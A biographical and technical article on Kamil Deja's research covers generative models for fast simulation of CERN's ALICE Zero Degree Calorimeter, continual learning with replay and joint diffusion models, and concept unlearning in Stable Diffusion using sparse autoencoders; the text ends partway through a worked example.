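# Kamil Deja, researcher of generative models in Warsaw

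## Career and early work on particle simulation for CERN

Kamil Deja is a computer scientist in Warsaw who studies generative models, which are trained on examples to produce new ones resembling them. He is an assistant professor at Warsaw University of Technology and leads the generative AI team at the IDEAS Research Institute, a Polish state research body. He began by simulating particle detectors for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, then worked on models that learn new data without forgetting the old. Since 2024 he has mostly worked on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. He studies what these models represent internally and how to remove or adjust it. In 2026 he received a distinction in the Lipski Prize, a Polish award for young computer scientists.

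### Education and posts

Deja received a master's degree in computer science from Warsaw University of Technology in 2018 and stayed there for his doctorate. The same year, he joined ALICE, the collaboration that runs one of the four large detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). His supervisor was Tomasz Trzciński, a computer vision researcher who was also chief scientist at the software company Tooploox at the time. Trzciński co-wrote most of Deja's CERN papers. Deja defended his thesis on generative models and continual learning with distinction on 9 October 2023.

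He also had research stays at Sapienza University in Rome, Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and, twice, Amazon Alexa, where he worked on speech. Warsaw University of Technology's *dr Kamil Deja* page lists two speech papers among his selected publications, one on automatically judging how similar two speakers sound (2022) and one on modelling accents with diffusion models (2023).

Deja gained a second affiliation around the end of his doctorate. *Machine Learning methods for simulating particle response in the Zero Degree Calorimeter* (Dubiński, Deja and colleagues, June 2023) lists only the university for him, but it already lists IDEAS NCBR, a research centre for artificial intelligence, as an affiliation for Trzciński. By June 2024, *Generative Diffusion Models for Fast Simulations of Particle Collisions at CERN* (Kita, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) listed IDEAS NCBR for Deja too.

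Despite their similar names, IDEAS NCBR and the IDEAS Research Institute, where Deja works now, are separate legal bodies. The National Centre for Research and Development, a state funding agency, founded IDEAS NCBR, according to the latter's page *Who are we?*. The ministries of digital affairs and national defence founded the IDEAS Research Institute, according to its job advertisement *Gen AI Engineer at Impact AI Lab (F/M)*. The new institute was created after a dispute over the leadership of IDEAS NCBR, and Deja and Trzciński both moved there. *ExpertSim* (Będkowski, Dubiński and colleagues, August 2025) lists Deja and Trzciński under the new institute and their co-author Filip Szatkowski under the old one. Another company, Akces NCBR, absorbed IDEAS NCBR on 12 December 2025.

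ELLIS lists him on its page *Kamil Deja* as a member of its European network of machine learning researchers, affiliated with the university and the new institute. He also heads a project for Poland's National Science Centre (NCN) on how reliable diffusion models are and how to make them unlearn false outputs. The same grant helped pay for ExpertSim, so some of his work for CERN has continued.

### The detector and the cost of simulating it

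Physicists at the LHC compare what their detectors record with simulations of what theory predicts they should record. According to Dubiński and colleagues, simulation uses over 50% of CERN's computing grid, a network of more than 500,000 processors in 170 centres.

Deja's 2018 paper with Trzciński and Łukasz Graczykowski dealt with ALICE's Time Projection Chamber, which records particle tracks. But his group spent years working on another ALICE detector, the Zero Degree Calorimeter (ZDC). When two heavy nuclei collide off-centre, the neutrons and protons outside the overlap fly straight on. The ZDC measures their energy, which is high in glancing collisions and low in head-on ones.

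*Fine-tuned Normalizing Flows for ALICE Zero Degree Calorimeter Fast Simulation* (Majerz, Otwinowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the neutron half of the device. It is a tungsten block 7 cm across and a metre deep, located 112.5 m from the collision point, with a 44 by 44 grid of quartz fibres running through it. An incoming particle sets off a shower of secondary particles. The charged ones emit Cherenkov light, which appears when a particle moves through a material faster than light does, and the fibres carry that light to sensors. Every second fibre feeds one common sensor, and the rest feed four others, one for each quadrant. The real device therefore produces only five numbers, called channels. A proton calorimeter with a 56 by 30 grid works the same way.

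The standard program, Geant4, is a Monte Carlo simulation. It follows a particle through matter, draws the outcome of each interaction at random from the known physics, and then does the same for the secondary particles. For the ZDC, it has to follow particles for more than a hundred metres. Most of this computation produces nothing, since over 95% of the roughly 8 million simulated particles in Dubiński and colleagues' data left no trace in the calorimeter.

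A learned simulator generates the grid of photon counts directly, as if it were a small greyscale image, without simulating the particle's path. Its input is nine numbers describing the particle (mass, charge, energy, three for momentum, three for position) and random noise, which is included because the same particle can produce quite different showers on different runs. Geant4 is still needed to produce the training examples, but it no longer has to run for every new collision.

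### Three kinds of generative model

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its latent representation, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the image from that list. Generating a new image requires giving the decoder a list that no image produced. A plain autoencoder does this badly because its lists are scattered, and a random one will probably fall in a gap between them. The variational autoencoder (VAE) closes the gaps by forcing the lists into a bell-shaped distribution from which one can draw at random, but its images are blurry. In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, a VAE put the particle showers in the right place but smeared them.

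A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. It consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns noise into an image, and the discriminator tries to distinguish generated images from real ones. GAN-generated showers look convincing but are often in the wrong place for the particle being simulated. The generator also tends to produce the same few outputs repeatedly, a failure known as mode collapse.

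Diffusion models generate a sample by removing random noise over many steps and run the network at every step, while a GAN runs it only once. This makes diffusion models slower, which is a serious drawback in a tool meant to be fast.

How close is a generated shower to a real one? Comparing pixels is no use, because two correct simulations of the same particle also differ. The field mostly compares the five channels, using the Wasserstein distance:

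$$W_1=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\int_0^1\left|F_i^{-1}(z)-\hat F_i^{-1}(z)\right|dz$$

Here $F_i^{-1}(z)$ is the photon count below which a share $z$ of the real responses in channel $i$ fall, and $\hat F_i^{-1}(z)$ is the same for the generated ones. This amounts to sorting the real and generated counts from lowest to highest, pairing them in order and averaging the gaps. A lower value is better. The measure compares the responses only as a population and ignores which particle each one belongs to, a limitation that turns out to matter.

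### The Sinkhorn autoencoder

Deja's own answer was an autoencoder without the bell-shaped cloud. Deja, Dubiński and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Sinkhorn Autoencoder with Noise Generator*, let the encoder arrange its codes however it likes and train a third network, the noise generator, to hit the places where the codes lie. Deja (2020) presented the method at a CERN workshop that October. One round of training runs like this:

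1. The encoder turns a batch of real calorimeter images $X$ into codes $E$.
2. The noise generator takes random numbers from a normal distribution, together with the particle properties $Q$, and turns them into codes $E'$ in the same space.
3. The decoder rebuilds the images from $E$. The reconstruction error corrects the encoder and the decoder.
4. The Sinkhorn loss measures how far the cloud $E'$ lies from the cloud $E$. This error corrects the noise generator and the encoder together, so each moves towards the other.

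The encoder is needed only for training. To simulate a particle, one feeds its properties and fresh noise to the noise generator, then passes the resulting code to the decoder.

The full loss has four terms:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{recon}}+\beta\,S(E\oplus Q,\;E'\oplus Q)+\delta R_s+\gamma\,\mathrm{reg}(\theta)$$

$L_{\text{recon}}$ is the reconstruction error. $R_s$ penalises codes in a batch for being too similar, which keeps the outputs varied. The last term constrains the network's weights. The Greek letters in front set how much each term counts.

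The interesting term is $S$. It rests on optimal transport, the cheapest way to move one cloud of points onto another, where each move costs half the squared distance. Finding the cheapest plan exactly takes too long, so Deja and colleagues add a small smoothing term that the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast iterative method, can handle. The smoothing has a side effect: a cloud compared with itself no longer costs zero. They correct for this by subtracting the self-costs:

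$$S(E,E')=\tilde S(E,E')-\tfrac12\big(\tilde S(E,E)+\tilde S(E',E')\big)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that they attach the particle's properties to each code before measuring distances. This is how the model learns which particle goes with which shower. Matching a code generated for a fast proton with the code of a slow neutron's shower now adds to the distance, so the noise generator learns to produce codes in the right region for each particle. A conditional VAE instead passes the properties to the encoder and decoder and packs all the codes into one common cloud, which the decoder then has to sort out.

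On 117,817 simulated responses, the Sinkhorn model reached a Wasserstein distance of 7.91, against 14.92 for a conditional VAE. The GAN did slightly better, at 6.95. Deja and colleagues also compared each generated response with a genuine simulation of the same particle. The average error was 13.50 for their model, 23.13 for the VAE and 68.27 for the GAN, while two genuine simulations of the same particle differ by 6.59. The GAN's showers were therefore realistic as a group but did not match the particles they were generated for. This makes the Sinkhorn model the more useful simulator of the two, despite its slightly worse Wasserstein distance.

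On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the GAN clearly outperformed the Sinkhorn model. In the journal version, Deja and colleagues concede that their model has minor trouble reproducing the full variety of the digits. The model also had no clear speed advantage, as Kita and colleagues later reported that it, a VAE and a GAN each took under a minute to generate 60,000 responses. In that comparison, the Sinkhorn model's Wasserstein distance was 6.3 and the VAE's was 6.4, so the wide gap of 2020 had nearly closed.

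In *Even Faster Simulations with Flow Matching* (2025), Maksymilian Wojnar of AGH University of Krakow, who builds competing simulators, calls the Sinkhorn paper the first use of machine learning for fast ZDC simulation and credits it with placing the centres of the showers better than the VAE and GAN did. The model still could not realistically reproduce the showers themselves, which appear as scattered flashes. Wojnar's *Applying generative neural networks for fast simulations of the ALICE (CERN) experiment* (2024) describes a simpler version that keeps the noise generator but replaces the Sinkhorn loss with an ordinary squared-distance loss.

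### Dubiński and the return to GANs

Jan Dubiński was a student when he co-wrote the Sinkhorn paper. He went on to a doctorate at the same university and now works on safe and trustworthy AI at NASK, according to the institute's *Jan Dubiński* page. With Deja and Trzciński, he returned to GANs and worked on mode collapse.

Other researchers had already tried to force variety into GANs by penalising a generator whose images barely change when the noise changes. For a calorimeter this overshoots. Some particles give nearly the same response every time, and for those variety is an error. Dubiński, Deja and colleagues (2022), in *Selectively increasing the diversity of GAN-generated samples*, therefore scale the penalty for each particle:

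$$L_{\text{div}}=f_{\text{div}}(c)\cdot\left(\frac{d_I\big(G(c,z_1),G(c,z_2)\big)}{d_z(z_1,z_2)}\right)^{-1}$$

The generator $G$ makes two images for the same particle $c$ from different noise, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the fraction measures how far apart the images are relative to the distance between $z_1$ and $z_2$. The factor $f_{\text{div}}(c)$ adds up how much each pixel varies across the real responses to that particle in the training data, on a scale from 0 to 1. The more those responses vary, the more strongly the method, SDI-GAN, pushes $G$ to vary its images, with almost no push when the responses are steady. SDI-GAN scored 4.5 (lower is better) on the ZDC data, against 7.6 for a plain GAN and 21.7 for a method that pushed for variety for every particle.

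The 2023 paper used simpler methods. Dubiński and colleagues first use a small classifier, which is right 95% of the time, to filter out particles that leave no trace. They then add a helper network that checks whether the brightest point of a shower is in the right place, which lowers the GAN's distance from 8.25 to 7.20. Without the helper, multiplying the GAN's output by a constant and widening the input noise, with both values chosen to minimise the distance, lowers it to 5.71. This larger improvement suggests that a good part of the measured error lay in overall brightness and spread.

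### Diffusion, then ExpertSim

In 2024 the group built the first diffusion simulator for the ZDC. Kita and colleagues adapted the design of text-to-image models, supplying the particle's properties through the cross-attention layers that normally take the prompt. With 500 denoising steps, the Wasserstein distance fell to 1.2, far lower than any earlier result, and producing 60,000 responses took 109 minutes on one graphics card. Fewer steps were faster but less accurate (4.7 at 100 steps), while 1,000 steps took twice as long and raised the distance to 1.8. Running the diffusion on compressed codes cut the time to under a minute, but the distance rose to 12.6, worse than the plain GAN.

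ExpertSim returns to GANs for their speed and uses three of them. Będkowski and colleagues observe that ZDC responses fall into roughly three groups: faint and scattered, medium, and bright and focused. A single small network has difficulty covering all three, so a router, also a small network, selects one of the three generators based on the particle's properties. Each generator trains with Dubiński's diversity penalty, a penalty for errors in total brightness, and the helper network from 2023. The router has two extra loss terms, one to spread the work across the generators and one to increase the differences in their average brightness.

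The design depends heavily on the second of those terms. Without it, the distance for the proton calorimeter rises from 1.59 to 6.80. Using two generators instead of three raises the distance to 2.71, and using four raises it to 3.26. Będkowski and colleagues read this as confirmation that there are three groups, but it could also mean that they tuned the router for three. The model is still least accurate on bright proton showers, with a distance of 7.06 for the brightest quarter of responses and between 1.06 and 1.27 for the other three quarters.

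On an ordinary processor, the kind ALICE's computing relies on, ExpertSim takes 314 seconds to generate 10,000 responses, while the Monte Carlo simulation takes 11,172 seconds. ExpertSim is therefore about 36 times faster. The speed-up in the group's earlier papers was hundredfold, but the ExpertSim measurement is more careful.

Researchers in Krakow have built alternatives to ExpertSim. Wojnar's model uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that learns a direct path from noise to data, and needs only 11 steps. Majerz and colleagues use normalizing flows, which turn noise into data through a chain of reversible transformations.

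| Simulator | Distance, neutron | Distance, proton | Time per response on a graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion (Kita and colleagues, 2024) | 1.2 | – | 109 ms |
| Flow matching (Wojnar, 2025) | 1.27 | 1.30 | 0.46 ms |
| ExpertSim (Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) | 1.34 | 1.59 | 0.33 ms |
| Normalizing flows (Majerz and colleagues, 2026) | 1.61 | – | – |

Będkowski and colleagues compare ExpertSim only with other GANs in their results table, and their claim that it outperforms all existing approaches does not hold against the diffusion and flow-matching figures. Small differences between papers mean little, because the groups use different data and training set-ups. For example, a plain GAN on the neutron calorimeter scores 8.2 in Kita's paper, 5.70 in Wojnar's and 2.42 in the ExpertSim paper. ExpertSim cuts the distance by 45% and flow matching by 78%, each compared with the GAN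 baseline in its own paper.

Majerz and colleagues point out that the evaluation metric, the Wasserstein distance, can favour a model whose overall statistics look right even when its responses fit the individual particles less well. The 2020 GAN had the same problem. They propose additional measures that check each particle's responses separately.

None of these models has yet changed how ALICE routinely simulates the ZDC. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that the collaboration leaves the calorimeter out of its default simulations because it slows them down too much. ALICE does use a GAN in production to simulate stray electrons in the Time Projection Chamber, with a tenfold speed-up. For the ZDC, ALICE is studying flow matching, which runs about a million times faster than the full simulation and would make it practical to include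 the detector by default.

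## Continual learning and the representations inside generative models

The beam energy at the LHC changes between periods of data taking, so a learned simulator has to be updated repeatedly with data unlike what it was trained on. Retraining from scratch each time takes a lot of computation, and the old data may no longer be available. Continual learning means training a model on data that arrives in stages, without access to all earlier data. Deja worked on it first with autoencoders and later with diffusion models.

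### Forgetting and replay

Suppose a network learns to draw zeros and ones, then trains on twos and threes. Training now adjusts the weights to reduce the error on only the new images, so it overwrites the weights that produced zeros and ones. This sharp loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. Zając, Deja and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Continual Learning of Diffusion Models*, ran this experiment on MNIST, giving a diffusion model two digits at a time in five stages, or tasks. By the end it drew only the last two digits, even when they asked for earlier ones.

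One remedy is replay, which mixes some saved images from earlier tasks into later training. But the set of saved images grows with every task, and privacy rules can forbid keeping the data at all. In 2017, Hanul Shin and colleagues introduced generative replay, which keeps a generator instead of the images. Before training on twos and threes, a researcher freezes a copy of the generator, uses it to produce zeros and ones, and trains the original on these images together with the new digits. The generated images can also keep a classifier from forgetting.

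The weak point is that the generator is also a neural network, so it forgets too. By the fifth task, it is learning zeros from images produced by an earlier version of itself, which also learned from generated images. Blur accumulates, and if one version never produces a zero with a slash through it, no later version can learn to. When the generator forgets, a classifier that depends on its images has no other source of examples from earlier tasks.

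### Multiband VAE

In *Multiband VAE* (2021, published at IJCAI 2022), Deja, Wawrzyński and colleagues tried to stop the damage as new data enters the model. In ordinary generative replay, a VAE starts fitting new images immediately, and their codes end up among the old ones. The network then learns to turn some old images into new ones before it can tell them apart. Multiband VAE first learns the new data separately. The name comes from radio, where stations use separate frequency bands to avoid interference.

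For each new task, training runs as follows:

1. A fresh local VAE trains on the new images only and learns a code $\lambda$ for each. After the first task, its decoder becomes the global decoder. After later tasks, only the codes are of use and the local decoder goes.
2. A small network, the translator, takes a code and the number of its task and maps them to a point in one common latent space. At first only the translator trains. The global decoder stays frozen, so the new data has to find a place in the common space without disturbing what is already there.
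3. The translator and the global decoder then train together. Their examples are the new images with their local codes, plus old images that frozen copies of the two networks generate from random codes.

The third step minimises the reconstruction error over all $k$ tasks so far:

$$\min_{\rho,\omega}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\|x^i-p_\omega\big(t_\rho(\lambda^i,i)\big)\right\|_2^2$$

Here $x^i$ are the images of task $i$, real or replayed, $t_\rho$ is the translator and $p_\omega$ is the global decoder. To generate an image, the method picks a task number and a code at random and passes them through both networks. It keeps only these networks between tasks, so its memory use does not grow.

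If the digit 1 appears in two tasks, the model should store both batches in the same part of the latent space, so that the second batch improves its drawings of the first. Giving each task its own region would be simpler, and a follow-up paper, *Adapt & Align* (2023), mentions placing each new task at right angles to the earlier ones, but separate regions prevent sharing. The translator allows sharing, and a rule that Deja and colleagues call controlled forgetting goes further. When the code of a replayed image lies very close to that of a real new image, the sharper real image replaces the replayed one as the training target.

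Most earlier tests used tasks with no classes in common. Deja and colleagues argue that this is too easy for a generator, because the task number alone determines which classes it must generate. They therefore added mixed splits, in which each task contains random proportions of all the classes. They measured results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images after another network has encoded them, with lower scores being better. For the calorimeter data they used the Wasserstein distance on the five channels, as in the Sinkhorn paper.

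| Method | MNIST, separate classes | MNIST, mixed | Fashion-MNIST, mixed | Omniglot, mixed | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | 136 | 120 | 137 | 106 | 29.7 |
| Generative replay | 120 | 254 | 133 | 92 | 11.1 |
| HyperCL | 62 | 148 | 155 | 115 | 7.8 |
| CURL | 107 | 181 | 83 | 26 | 16.8 |
| Lifelong-VAE | 173 | 224 | 201 | 93 | 7.7 |
| Lifelong-VAEGAN | 48 | 131 | 108 | 63 | 15.1 |
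| Multiband VAE | 24 | 41 | 82 | 41 | 6.6 |

Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and Omniglot contains handwritten characters. Elastic weight consolidation slows changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In HyperCL, a second network produces the generator's weights. CURL, the strongest competing method on the mixed splits of Fashion-MNIST and Omniglot, adds new components to the model as it learns and keeps some original images, so it does not have the same memory limit.

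The CERN test used the calorimeter responses from the Sinkhorn work, divided into five tasks by the energy of the incoming particle. Showers grow with energy, so neighbouring tasks partly overlap. Multiband VAE improved on some earlier energy ranges after training on later ones, while plain replay had difficulty maintaining quality on the old ones. Multiband VAE's lead over the best competing methods is modest. A convolutional version did better on nearly all the image datasets but scored 8.1 here, behind both HyperCL and Lifelong-VAE.

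On CelebA, a set of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, the method nearly matched a VAE trained on all the data at once (FID 89 against 88), but only when every task had almost the same mix of classes. When the tasks had separate classes, its FID was 95.

On mixed MNIST, splitting the training into two stages cut the FID from 254 to 64. Adding the translator lowered it to 53, then binary codes lowered it to 44 and controlled forgetting to 41. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the new data separately first, and much less from aligning the codes, the idea in the paper's title.

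### The thesis

Deja's thesis, *Data representations in generative modelling* (2023), collects five papers on how generative models organise what they learn. A model that draws faces well probably stores something like the colour, length and style of hair, not just pixel values. Deja examines how to encode examples so that a model can generate from them, whether these representations are useful for anything besides generation, and what happens to them when the model trains on more data.

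The Sinkhorn autoencoder belongs to the first question and Multiband VAE to the third. Another of the five papers presents BinPlay, an autoencoder that stores past examples as binary codes, which serves both to compress images and to replay them. The remaining two are about diffusion models. These have no single compressed code to examine, only a long series of noisy images and the activations of the network that cleans them. (An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer outputs while the network runs.)

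### Where a diffusion model generates

Deja worked on the first of the two diffusion papers in Amsterdam with Anna Kuzina and Jakub Tomczak. When a diffusion model starts generating, its input is nothing but noise, so there is no picture to uncover and the model has to invent one. Deja, Trzciński and colleagues (2022), in *On Analyzing Generative and Denoising Capabilities of Diffusion-based Deep Generative Models*, looked for the point where inventing gives way to cleaning. They began with the ratio of signal to noise after $t$ steps of adding noise to an image $x_0$:

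$$\mathrm{SNR}(x_0,t)=\frac{\bar\alpha_t\,x_0^2}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise builds up. The ratio drops fastest over the first 10% of steps. With a common noise schedule, the noise outweighs the image after about 20% of the steps.

In a more telling experiment, Deja and colleagues used a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They added noise to CIFAR-10 images and to CelebA faces, which the model had never seen, then had the model restore them and measured the error. When they added noise for up to about 10% of the steps, the model restored the faces as well as the CIFAR-10 images. Beyond that, the error on the faces grew faster. So the model's noise removal hardly depends on its training data in the steps nearest the finished image, but in the other steps the model relies on what it has learned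 about that data.

If the two jobs are separate, a different network should be able to do each. Deja and colleagues built DAED, in which diffusion produces a slightly noisy image and an autoencoder cleans it in one pass. With the usual training loss, this made CIFAR-10 images worse, raising the FID from 7.2 to 14.8 when the autoencoder replaced one of 1,000 steps and to 19 when it replaced 100. With an older loss, the split helped, lowering the FID from 26 to 15. The step nearest the clean image accounts for about 75% of that older loss, so a single network is trained mostly on cleaning.

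DAED also restored images from unfamiliar datasets with less error than ordinary diffusion models, which tended to add details typical of their own training data. But it does so by smoothing the images, and measuring average error per pixel favors smooth results. Deja and colleagues call the boundary between generating and denoising fluid, and the drop in quality after replacing a single step supports this view.

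### One network that classifies and generates

The second diffusion paper, *Learning Data Representations with Joint Diffusion Models* (Deja, Trzcinski and Tomczak, 2023), examined the network's activations. Most diffusion models of the time used a U-Net, whose encoder turns the noisy image into features at several levels of detail and whose decoder uses them to predict the noise. Deja and his coauthors averaged the features at each level, joined the averages into one vector and trained simple classifiers on it.

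On CelebA, they tested 40 attributes at ten noise levels. Hair colour was recognisable from the features even at high noise, while glasses and necklaces became recognisable only when the image was nearly clean. A diffusion model thus determines the coarse properties of a picture before the fine ones. On CIFAR-10, the features from an ordinary diffusion model gave 80.9% classification accuracy, compared with 94.0% for a network trained to classify.

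The joint model therefore learns to classify and generate images at the same time. The classifier and the decoder share the encoder, and the training loss is the sum of the classification error and the diffusion error. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy to 96.4%, with an FID of 7.9 compared with 7.2 for diffusion alone. Earlier models that did both reached 95.9% accuracy at best, and none had an FID below 20. Deja and colleagues suggest that the shared encoder becomes more robust because it also has to process noisy images.

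Sharing the encoder also gives control over the output. At each step, one can adjust the features to make the classifier more confident of a chosen class before the decoder continues. This lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 to 6.4, but it also makes the images less varied. When Deja and colleagues adjusted the features strongly towards "plane", the planes became more convincing but the backgrounds were almost identical.

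They also used the method to explain the classifier's decisions. On 27,558 images of blood cells, the joint model recognised malaria infection with 98% accuracy. They added some noise to an image, then removed it while shifting the features towards the opposite diagnosis. This erased the parasite from infected cells or added one to healthy cells, and the difference between the two images showed which part of the cell the decision depended on.

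### What diffusion models forget

In 2023, Zając and colleagues combined the two lines of work by comparing standard continual learning methods on diffusion models. Besides FID, they measured bits per dimension, a standard score for how well a model predicts the data. Forgetting barely affected this score. A model trained without any protection against forgetting could no longer draw the earlier digits, but its score worsened by only 0.10 on average, to 2.13. The score worsened more, by 0.72, for a model that replayed stored images and could still draw those digits.

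The split between generating and denoising explains this odd result. Bits per dimension depends mostly on the steps nearest the clean image, where the model only removes noise, and the model keeps that ability whatever it trains on next. It loses the ability to make a picture out of heavy noise, but that loss hardly affects the score.

The best method in the comparison, and one of the simplest, stored 200 real images per task and gave them a weight of only 0.01 in the training loss. Its FID was 6.4 on MNIST, against 10.4 for generative replay, and 18.3 on Fashion-MNIST, against 31.6. At full weight, the model memorised the stored images, and its FID on MNIST was 15.6. These results weaken the case for generative replay, which makes sense mainly where nobody may keep even a few hundred images. However, Zając and colleagues tested only these two simple datasets.

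### GUIDE

Researchers who replay stored images choose carefully which ones to keep, but generative replay usually takes whatever the generator produces, mostly typical examples that the classifier already gets right. *GUIDE* (Cywiński, Deja and colleagues, 2024) instead generates examples from earlier tasks that the classifier is about to get wrong. Bartosz Cywiński was a student at the university at the time, and the paper appeared at the ECAI conference in 2025.

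The trick is to push the generator towards classes it has never seen. Suppose a diffusion model has trained only on goldfish and tiger sharks, while the classifier is now learning new classes. At every denoising step, GUIDE estimates the finished image, shows it to the classifier and changes the predicted noise:

$$\hat\epsilon(x_t)=\epsilon(x_t,y_{\text{old}})+s\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell\big(f(\hat z_0(x_t)),\,y_{\text{new}}\big)$$

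Here $\epsilon(x_t,y_{\text{old}})$ is the noise that the generator predicts for the old class, $\hat z_0(x_t)$ is the estimated finished image, $f$ is the classifier, $\ell$ is its error with respect to the new class, and $s$ is the strength of the push. The generator cannot draw a snowmobile, so pushing it towards that class produces a fish on a snowy background. In an early demonstration, a push towards "baguette" produced oblong fish. Each picture still shows the old class but resembles the new one, which makes it useful for training the classifier to tell them apart.

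Cywiński and colleagues checked that these pictures lie near the border between classes. A slight, deliberate change to the pixels altered the classifier's answer for 73% of them, compared with 55% of those from ordinary replay. Pushing towards the old classes instead, which makes the pictures more typical, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 (100 classes in five tasks) only from 28.3% to 31.4%, while GUIDE reached 41.7%.

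GUIDE does not protect the generator, which still learns old classes from its own output. Early results in the paper suggest that the generator's pictures lose variety from task to task. On CIFAR-100, the classifier's accuracy on the first 20 classes fell from 85% to 11% by the end of the fifth task.

### JDCL

In *Joint Diffusion Models in Continual Learning* (ICCV 2025), Skierś and Deja suspected instead that transferring knowledge from a generator to a separate classifier is itself harmful. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 until it stopped improving, then continued training it on images from a diffusion model that had learned the same dataset. Accuracy dropped sharply, even though there was nothing new to learn. The joint diffusion model lost much less accuracy under the same treatment.

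Their method, JDCL, uses that joint model and follows the two stages of Multiband VAE. First, a copy of the current model trains on the new data alone. The old model and the copy then each generate images and label them with their own classifiers. Finally, the old model trains only on these synthetic images. For each one, it learns to reproduce the outputs of the model that generated the image, which is called knowledge distillation.

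The first four columns of figures in the table below give accuracy in per cent after the last task. The bottom row shows results for a classifier that keeps all the old data.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | ImageNet100, 5 tasks | GPU-hours, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative replay with diffusion | 59.0 | 28.3 | 15.9 | 23.9 | 28.0 |
| GUIDE | 64.5 | 41.7 | 26.1 | 39.1 | 30.6 |
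| JDCL | 83.7 | 48.0 | 29.0 | 54.5 | 53.8 |
| All old data kept | 86.4 | 73.1 | 64.2 | 50.6 | – |

JDCL's strongest result is on CIFAR-10, where it scores less than three points below a classifier with access to all the data. On CIFAR-100 the gap remains large, and with ten tasks JDCL only matches a distillation method that uses no generator (29.0%). But it retains more of what it learned earlier than GUIDE does, with 40% accuracy on the first 20 classes after five tasks.

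Removing any of the three components lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10, to 68.4% with a separate generator and classifier, to 48.2% without distillation and to 36.7% without the two stages. JDCL takes almost twice as much computing time as GUIDE, although a lower-precision version needs 27.2 GPU-hours and reaches 78.1%.

JDCL is weaker when labels are scarce and there are many classes. With labels on 5% of the images, it beat methods that store old examples when tested on CIFAR-10, but not on CIFAR-100. There it reached 26.4%, while the best of those methods reached 31.4% with 500 stored images and 46.0% with 5,120. Skierś and Deja attribute this to the classifier, which gets so little signal from a few labels that the joint training becomes unbalanced.

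## Removing concepts from image generators with sparse autoencoders

Deja spent years trying to stop generative models from forgetting, and later began working on making them forget deliberately. His National Science Centre grant covers both. According to its project summary, *From Art to Science*, he plans to add knowledge that trained diffusion models lack, make them unlearn false outputs, and update them with new data without harming what they already know. His reasons are scientific. A simulator that omits or invents a physical phenomenon is a more serious problem than a generator of funny pictures that rarely draws red cats, because it can lead researchers to wrong conclusions.

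The same grant helped pay for SAeUron, a method for concept unlearning, which means making a trained model stop producing a chosen object or style while keeping its other abilities. Cywiński and Deja (2025) point out that image generators can produce pornography or copy artists' styles without consent, and that retraining them on cleaned-up data costs too much. They add that existing unlearning methods give little insight into what they change inside the model. Deja used the same arguments in the abstract of a talk for AI Safety Poland (2025), a community that works on reducing the risks of AI. His papers, the grant and that abstract are the record of why he thinks unlearning and interpretability matter, and none of them contains a position on AI risk in general.

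Bartosz Cywiński has written papers with Deja since 2023, including GUIDE, the replay method for classifiers. Cywiński is now a doctoral student under Trzciński and still works closely with Deja, and he has also begun researching language models. In May 2025 he released a preprint on extracting hidden knowledge from them, and that June he joined MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, under Arthur Conmy and Sam Marks.

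### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAeUron works on Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator. For each patch of the image, the layer that Cywiński and Deja chose outputs an activation of 1,280 numbers. These are hard to interpret individually because a single number can help represent many unrelated concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The entries are its features, and ideally each matches one concept that a person can recognise, such as a cat's ears. The encoder and decoder are:

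$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns it into 20,480 numbers, one for each feature, and TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features, so the reconstruction $\hat x$ is a weighted sum of 32 of them plus a fixed offset, $b_{\text{pre}}$. During training the limit of 32 applies only on average over a batch, so a detailed patch can use more features than a plain background.

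Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat x$, with an extra term to revive features that have stopped activating. It uses no labels for what the images show. Earlier researchers had trained a separate SAE for each denoising step or used a generator that needs only one step. Cywiński and Deja instead trained a single SAE on activations from all 50 steps of an ordinary diffusion model.

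They needed one SAE for objects and another for styles, because different parts of Stable Diffusion specialise in each. To find those parts, they disabled the blocks containing cross-attention layers one at a time and looked at the resulting images. Disabling one block almost completely removed the style, while disabling another badly damaged the objects. Training took 28 hours for the object SAE and 59 hours for the style SAE, on a single graphics card.

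### Finding and blocking a concept

Suppose the aim is to remove cats. Cywiński and Deja run the generator on prompts with and without cats, record how strongly each feature activates, and give feature $i$ a score $s_i$ at each denoising step:

$$s_i=\frac{a_i}{\delta+\sum_j a_j}-\frac{b_i}{\delta+\sum_j b_j}$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature's average activation at that step over images with the concept, $b_i$ is its average over images without the concept, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The score is the feature's share of all feature activity when the concept is present, minus its share when the concept is absent.

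The following example uses invented numbers and an SAE with only three features:

| Feature | Average, cat images | Share | Average, other images | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Fur | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Grass | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.65 | −0.25 |

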